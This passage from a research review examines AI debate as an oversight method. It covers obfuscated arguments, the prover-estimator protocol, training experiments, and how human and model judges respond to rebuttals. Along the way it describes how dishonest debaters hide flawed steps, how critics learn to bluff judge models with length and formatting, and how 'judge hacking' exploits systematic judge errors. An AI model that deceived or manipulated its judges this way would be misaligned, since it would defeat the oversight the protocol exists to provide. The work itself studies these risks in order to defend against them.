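Giving the proposer a longer turn, so that it can write out its whole argument for the critic to challenge, may not make the debate more useful. If the argument has 1,000 steps, a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every step, and the debate would be unnecessary. Longer arguments may be impossible to write out in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this can be true even when the AI system reached its answer by a short calculation.

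A commenter suggested debating whether the argument is obfuscated. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no factors below some value and none above it, and the critic would know that one of these claims was false but not which. Barnes and Christiano think the critic could probably still win a debate about obfuscation here, by persuading the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one therefore proves little. But in a physics debate, an expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have gone wrong before, and it is hard to justify that distrust to a layperson step by step.

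### Estimating doubt instead of locating the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. The proposer, called the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator replaces the critic and estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then decides which subclaim to examine next, a choice that earlier protocols of this kind gave the critic.

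They compare this with reviewing a program. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but can tell which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests. The programmer has to supply enough evidence to remove the doubt, and the reviewer doesn't have to prove that a particular line is wrong.

The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
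2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The system works out what these imply for the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if it predicted the direction of any difference, and loses if it predicted the opposite.
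5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the system compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement instead.

Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a 90 per cent probability of being true. The claim depends on two subclaims, and the estimator then puts the chance that both are true at 36 per cent. If the prover had called 90 per cent too high, it gains in proportion to the 54-point difference and the estimator loses the same amount, which penalises the estimator for being inconsistent. The prover has to be consistent too, because in the last round the system obtains its evidence by running the prover without the rest of the debate, much as in cross-examination.

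The estimator can use this protocol to resist an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of those into ten more, and one of those into ten again, so that the full argument would have 1,000 steps with one hidden error. The estimator says that the overall claim is false and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely to be true at the first level, 99 per cent at the second, and 99.9 per cent at the third. These estimates are consistent with one another. If the prover ends at a true step, as it almost always will, it can show that the estimator was wrong by only 0.1 percentage points. This earns the prover almost nothing, and it also misses the small initial reward for having the estimator agree with its answer.

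### The stability assumption and the proof

The same tactic could let a dishonest estimator cast doubt on a true claim. If a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, a 5 per cent doubt about each can add up to a 50 per cent doubt about the conclusion. None of the ten estimates is far from the truth, so the prover has little to gain by challenging any one of them.

The protocol therefore relies on stability, which limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If an argument has ten subclaims and needs all of them, ρ is 10. In the earlier example of a claim that two thirds of published papers support, ρ is 4 however many papers there are, so a 5 per cent chance of error about each paper creates at most a 20 per cent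 chance of error about what the majority found.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with *d* levels of subclaims:

- An honest prover that can answer all its subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

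The prover therefore does best by answering correctly and choosing a stable argument. The estimator must have more computing power than the prover. The excess is modest if each claim has only a few subclaims, but it grows quickly with their number because the formula contains a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Stability also affects how much training is needed. If a critic challenges one of ten subclaims at random on each of three levels, it catches a single hidden error about once in 1,000 debates. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, getting a useful training signal would take on the order of 64 debates, although the theory leaves out constants that could raise that number considerably.

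These guarantees concern average rewards, so an individual debate can still reward a wrong answer. They also protect better against accepting wrong answers than against rejecting right ones. If a prover knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the mathematical parts of an argument to proof-checking software.

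The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so it cannot run in practice. Training would have to find such an estimator another way. In an earlier version of the theorem, the definition of stability left an error in the main proof. A July 2026 revision fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.

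### A test with trained language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play both the prover and the estimator, using questions about passages several thousand words long. Both models started as a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, and later runs used 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

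The researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). An estimator that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.25. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates but the prover only after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's current strategy, as the theory requires.

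Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent without a clear upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger versions did no better: their Brier scores still fluctuated widely, and their prover rewards were close to zero. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it could read the passage.

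Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not automatically produce behaviour that models can learn through this kind of training. They say that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their experiment supports that claim only weakly, because even the largest model they tested was far smaller than the systems that debate is meant to supervise. They would also have updated the prover at most 20 times in a run of 100 batches, which could be enough to explain why it changed so little. They could not easily train for longer, because the 8-billion-parameter model needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 batches.

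The results also provide little evidence about obfuscation, because the researchers kept the debates shallow and did not construct arguments with hidden flaws. The protocol failed even without the problem it was designed to solve. A prover must be able to divide a claim into relevant parts before it can hide an error in them. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure that the judge's verdicts are reliable, then checking that the subclaims make sense, and then training the estimator on its own. They would test the protocol on arguments with hidden errors only after joint training works.

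### Finding out why a rebuttal failed

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the designer needs to know what stopped the critic from exposing it. Each of four possible causes requires a different change to the protocol.

| Cause | What to look for | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| No turn left | The false claim first appears after the critic's last turn | One more turn |
| No room in the turn | The critic knows a necessary step but leaves it out | A higher word limit |
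| Evasive opponent | The opponent changes the meaning of a term between replies | Cross-examination |
| No locatable flaw | The critic cannot name the false step even without limits | A more stable argument, or an estimator |

When a question has a known answer, the designer can first ask the critic to name the false step outside the debate, with no word limit. If it can't, more turns or words are unlikely to help, and the designer should try a more capable critic. If that critic finds the flaw, the original critic was too weak. Otherwise, the argument may be obfuscated. Planting an error in an otherwise sound argument makes this test clearer, because the designer then knows which step is false.

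If the critic can name the false step, the transcript should show whether it had a chance to do so and whether it finished explaining. The designer can then rerun the debate from the point where it went wrong, changing one rule at a time. Giving the critic an extra turn may appear useless if the opponent uses its next reply to redefine a term again, so that test is worth repeating with cross-examination.

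Evasion and obfuscation can look alike in a transcript because in both cases the critic's objections all seem to fail. Questioning copies of the opponent helps distinguish the two. If the opponent is being evasive, its copies either contradict each other or commit to a meaning under which one of its claims is false. If the argument is obfuscated, the copies can agree on every definition and the critic still won't know which step to attack.

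Sometimes the judge accepts a flawed answer even though the critic explained the flaw completely and the opponent didn't change the answer's meaning. In that case, the designer should examine the judge before changing the turn rules.

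## How human audiences and judge models respond to rebuttals

Most experiments that vary the turn rules use judge models, because having a model read thousands of debates costs little. A rule that works for a judge model may fail with a human judge if people respond to rebuttals differently. Two studies gave similar debates to both people and judge models, and their results seem at first to conflict on which are the better judges.

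### The same debates before people and models

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. The false statement fits a broader mistaken belief that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

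The researchers recruited people online and asked them first about the broad belief, then about the specific pair, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Participants then read a debate or held a consultancy session, and chose between two statements again. The researchers analysed judgments from 507 people across five experiments. About half the people in each experiment began with the mistaken broad belief, so the study could detect changes of mind in both directions.

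Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, writing simultaneously in turns of up to 100 words. Each knew the opposing statement from the start and could attack it in the opening turn. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde's commercial service as proof that a market had existed. In the same round, the other wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The first debater had two more turns to answer this.

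The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after a debate. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are derived from the changes of mind the researchers report.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
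| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |

Three small open models did worse after reading the debates. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4 to 62.8 per cent, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2 to 58.6, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3 to 47.5. Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly misses the usual threshold.

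People gained 16 percentage points in accuracy, far more than any model, but they also had far more errors to correct. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their initial wrong answers than people did. These shares are based on few cases. GPT-5.2 began with 30 wrong answers, which came from only about 15 pairs of statements because each debate appeared in two versions with the speeches swapped. People also change their answers easily when they are guessing, and their average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100.

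The debates helped people who began with the mistaken broad belief more than those who began with the right one. After three turns of argument, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent in the first group and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent in the second. Each group had fewer than 50 members, and neither change is statistically significant by itself.

### Unequal starting points and identical turn rules

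The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* overstates the study's results, because GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemini 3 Flash had little room to improve. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

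They also tried to give models and people a similar starting point by instructing each judge model to hold either the right or the mistaken broad belief. Average accuracy before the debates was 50 to 54 per cent. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Pro had risen from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had hardly changed. Some groups of judges changed much more than these averages. Among judges given the mistaken belief, accuracy fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 but rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

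However, an instructed belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that ignored a good rebuttal may have been following the first instruction.

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is also based on far fewer than 507 judgments, since it comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered about the same statements. With so few people, the final figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 68 per cent. Another 232 people answered before and after reading a debate, as the first stage of two experiments on discussion, and improved less. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent among those who later talked to other people, and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent among those who later talked to AI models. Neither rise is statistically significant.

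In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The change in accuracy among the 92 people who judged a debate alone was about 19 points better, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But the debate judges started 10 points lower, so they finished only 9 points higher, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The study used one set of turn rules for every debate, whether people or models were judging. It therefore provides no evidence that people and models need different rules, only that they may benefit differently from the same ones. A designer could test the effect of turn rules by showing both people and models the same debates stopped after one turn and after three. With accuracy near 60 per cent, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between the versions would require nearly 400 people per version. A group of 92 is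 large enough to detect only differences of about 20 points.

### COVID-19 claims and the opposite ranking

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ranked the judges in the opposite order in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, and both had reference sources to cite. Each debate had three rounds, and the judge could question either debater after each round.

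The human judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who together completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about 7 points from debate. GPT-4o reached 69.8 per cent as a judge after debate, almost the same as people. When the researchers gave it personas that matched the human judges' age, politics and views on COVID-19, it reached 78.5 per cent.

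The two studies conflict less than these rankings suggest, because one emphasises how much judges improve and the other their final accuracy. All five large models in the supersonic flight experiment were also much more accurate than people after the debate, at 79 to 96 per cent against 58. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of judges covers only accuracy after the debate, and ranking the models by improvement would also require their accuracy beforehand.

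Prior knowledge could explain much of the models' lead in both studies. Findings about COVID-19 were widely available when developers trained GPT-4o, so the judge could draw on its memory as well as the debate. When Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, which made memory of little use, people did better than models under every protocol. Those models were also older and weaker than those in the later studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

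GPT-4o's memory does not explain why personas helped, because the model had the same memory without one. In one version, the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it, but accuracy was 77.3 per cent even when they did not know it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the judge's own instructions. Personas in that study described a whole person, while the instructions that Carro's team gave its models stated a belief that was wrong half the time. This difference may be why the same broad technique helped in only one of the studies.

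The studies also differ in several rules that affect rebuttals. In the COVID-19 debates, judges could ask about a point the debaters had skipped, and both sides had sources to quote. The debaters on supersonic flight received no questions and no sources. The subjects, debaters and judges differed too, so comparing the studies can't show how much the turn rules contributed to the different results.

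### When no opponent replies

Judges abandoned right answers more often in the COVID-19 consultancies, where false arguments met no rebuttal, than in the debates. In 140 of the consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge had abandoned the right answer by the end of about half of these. In the debates, judges who began with the right answer abandoned it 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on how confident they had been.

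An opponent also makes it harder to persuade judges of the truth. When an unopposed consultant argued for the right answer to a judge who began with the wrong one, the judge accepted it in 75 per cent of sessions. In debates, judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it 62 per cent of the time if they had little confidence in it, 50 per cent if they had moderate confidence and 33 per cent if they were sure. This loss is worth accepting because a judge does not know whether a consultant is honest. Half of the consultants argued for wrong answers, and the harm they did cancelled out the benefit of the others.

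Missing rebuttals also affect judges' confidence. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, but their accuracy did not improve. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. Ending a session once the judge is confident could therefore leave a false argument unanswered.

Both consultancy experiments removed the opponent altogether, so they do not show what happens when a rebuttal comes late, after the judge has had time to settle on a view, or when only the final claim goes unanswered.

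### Rules that discourage people from arguing

The chance to reply can also affect whether debaters say anything useful at all. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, studied this in a laboratory game with 165 people, mostly undergraduates. In each of 20 rounds, the computer put participants into groups with two speakers and a listener. The listener had a secret best number, either 0 or 10, and had to choose a number from 0 to 10 without being told which was best. One speaker wanted the listener to choose 0 and the other wanted 10.

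Each speaker could send an argument or an empty message. An argument convinced the listener only if it matched the listener's best number, so a listener who received both arguments always learned the answer. Each person earned 100 tokens minus the squared distance between the listener's choice and the number that person wanted. A listener with no information did best by choosing 5, which gave each speaker 75 tokens.

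In one version of the game, listeners could not tell what an unconvincing argument had been for, so it taught them nothing. If listeners choose as well as they can, a speaker's average payoff is:

| | Opponent argues | Opponent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker argues | 50 | 87.5 |
| Speaker stays silent | 37.5 | 75 |

When both sides speak simultaneously, each earns more by arguing, whatever the opponent does. With sequential turns and a guaranteed chance to reply, the first speaker has to consider the opponent's reply. If the first speaker argues and fails to convince the listener, the opponent will respond, and the first speaker's average payoff drops to 50 tokens, compared with 75 if both stay silent.

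People followed this reasoning more closely as they gained experience. With simultaneous turns, speakers sent an argument 67 per cent of the time. With sequential turns, the first speaker sent one 51 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 20 per cent in the last five. As a result, listeners learned less when speakers could reply to each other. In the last five rounds, listeners received enough information to know their best number 42.5 per cent of the time with sequential turns and 65.9 per cent with simultaneous turns.

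When listeners could learn from unconvincing arguments, speakers chose to argue about a third of the time under both turn-order rules. A lone argument always revealed the listener's number, whichever side it supported, so a speaker risked losing everything even if the opponent never replied.

Dickson and colleagues studied honest arguments about what suits the listener, and nobody in their game could make or rebut a false claim. Their speakers also earned more in total by staying silent (150 tokens) than by informing the listener (100). In a zero-sum AI debate, the debaters' combined reward is fixed, so they have no such incentive to stay silent. A designer could create one by accident, for example by rewarding both sides generously for an undecided debate. Debaters might then learn not to challenge each other's weak claims, and extra rebuttal turns would go unused.

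### Skilled persuasion without a critic

AI systems can now change people's minds more effectively than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports almost 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 participants, mostly about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one persuader.

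The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

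None of these conversations included a critic, so only the person being persuaded could object. A typical conversation had six exchanges. The results therefore apply more directly to consultancy than to debate, where an equally capable system argues for the other side. Policy questions also have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion is not necessarily a mistake. The experiments do show how strongly a persuasive system might move a human judge if no rebuttal follows.

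The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait 92 seconds before each reply. Its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell to zero. The restricted AI still moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted one.

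A word limit may make a misleading argument less persuasive to a human judge, but the argument could still do harm, and the limit would weaken an honest rebuttal too. The size of the effect in a written debate is uncertain because the experiment changed the length and speed of replies together, and a judge who reads a finished transcript doesn't wait for replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information the AI could deliver, but one of their own results complicates this. After coaching, the human debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They had started from about three such claims, so the increase may have been too small to matter. These conversations could not address the more important question for debate protocols, which is what happens when two systems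 can both supply many claims and a person has to decide which ones to believe.

### How each kind of judge goes wrong

One good rebuttal may not change the beliefs that human judges bring to a debate. For example, the people who doubted that supersonic aircraft existed had to revise that belief before the true statement about a ban made sense. An honest critic may need a turn to correct such a belief before it can rebut the disputed claim, and a strict word limit may not leave room for both. The critic also has to know what the judge believes. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but did not share them with the debaters, so the debaters could not choose which misunderstanding to correct.

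Human judges are also limited by their attention. The 100-word limit in that study was partly meant to keep people reading. Even so, the researchers recruited about 690 people and analysed only 507, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously quickly and removing a few at random to balance the groups. The published accuracy is therefore for people who paid attention. A company that routinely uses human judges would have to make similar checks or expect worse verdicts, since a rebuttal helps little if the judge only skims it.

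Judge models read every word but give weight to the wrong things. In the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, judge models favoured longer critiques, and critics learned to bluff using bold type and capitals. Elasky and colleagues found that judges often accepted whatever the critic concluded. Parrish and colleagues found a smaller bias towards length in human judges. A debater can discover and exploit such a weakness more easily in a judge model, because a model in training argues before the same judge thousands of times.

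Small judge models can also be very sensitive to order. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first in each round, and 42 per cent of the time when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68 and 27 per cent. The speeches were simultaneous, so both arrangements contained the same words and neither debater had an extra chance to reply. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

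This bias would be especially damaging in a proposer-critic protocol, where the proposal always precedes the critique. An honest critic could write a complete rebuttal and still lose because it spoke second. In the 2025 debates about moral dilemmas, by contrast, a different judge model favoured the later speaker when turns were sequential. Designers cannot assume that speaking later helps the critic, and have to measure the effect for each judge and format. Carro and colleagues also swapped the order of speeches for human judges, but they report accuracy by position only for models, so their study does not show whether people share this bias.

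Low confidence was a more useful sign of error in people than in judge models. Among people who read debates alone or before a group discussion, 61 per cent of final judgments were correct, compared with 74 per cent of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75. A designer could accept the more confident judgments and send the rest to another judge, although only 28 per cent would qualify at a threshold of 85. Gemma's confidence stayed near the top of the scale even when its accuracy fell sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 judges instructed to hold a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so filtering by confidence would have discarded the correct verdicts.

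Human audiences are still overconfident. Rahman and colleagues found that people who were more than 80 per cent sure were right much less often than that. Debate reduced the problem, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 in consultancy.

### Using several judges

If different judges make different mistakes, a panel might catch what one judge misses. To test this with people, Carro's team afterwards grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debates and 62.5 per cent after them. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent, a difference of two panels.

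These gains of 19 points are larger than the 13 points by which the same people improved individually, partly because of how majority voting works. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This is 42.5 per cent when *p* is 0.45 and 61.9 per cent when *p* is 0.58. Voting moves accuracy further from 50 per cent in either direction, so it exaggerates an improvement that crosses that point. A panel is therefore useful only once the rebuttals have brought the average judge above 50 per cent.

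Discussing a debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. When people talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose by 5 points. Among people who discussed a debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent. Both changes in accuracy are within the range of chance.

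Panels of judge models gained less. The table shows results for panels of three before they read anything, after the debate, and after any discussion.

| Panel | Before | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
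| Claude Sonnet 4, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

None of the gains for models is statistically significant, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design made large gains unlikely, because the researchers instructed a majority of the judges in half of the panels to hold the mistaken belief, and a vote among copies of one model with the same instructions mostly reflects those instructions.

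Accuracy fell by 5 points when the models were forced to agree, but much of that fall could be due to scoring, because the researchers counted the 4 per cent of panels that never reached agreement as wrong. The discussions did show pressure to conform. When agreement was compulsory, 54 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5 per cent of those in the majority. When it was optional, minority judges who were right had been more confident than those who were wrong, yet they changed their answers somewhat more often.

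This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could have caused the difference.

The idea of a jury comes partly from theoretical work on judges with predictable flaws. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. Random errors are less dangerous because a debater cannot plan for them and they tend to cancel out when several judges vote. If every judge misreads the same kind of claim, a debater can steer the debate towards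 such claims, and adding more judges with the same flaw does not help.

Small average gains from a jury are weak evidence that it would protect against a debater that looks for claims the judges would get wrong. In the experiments with juries, the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had written and had no chance to look for such claims. Voudouris and colleagues consider the average claim less important than the worst one a debater could reach. Training against a mixed jury would reward a debater for finding errors that all the jurors share, which might include the biases towards length and confident language that both people and models have.
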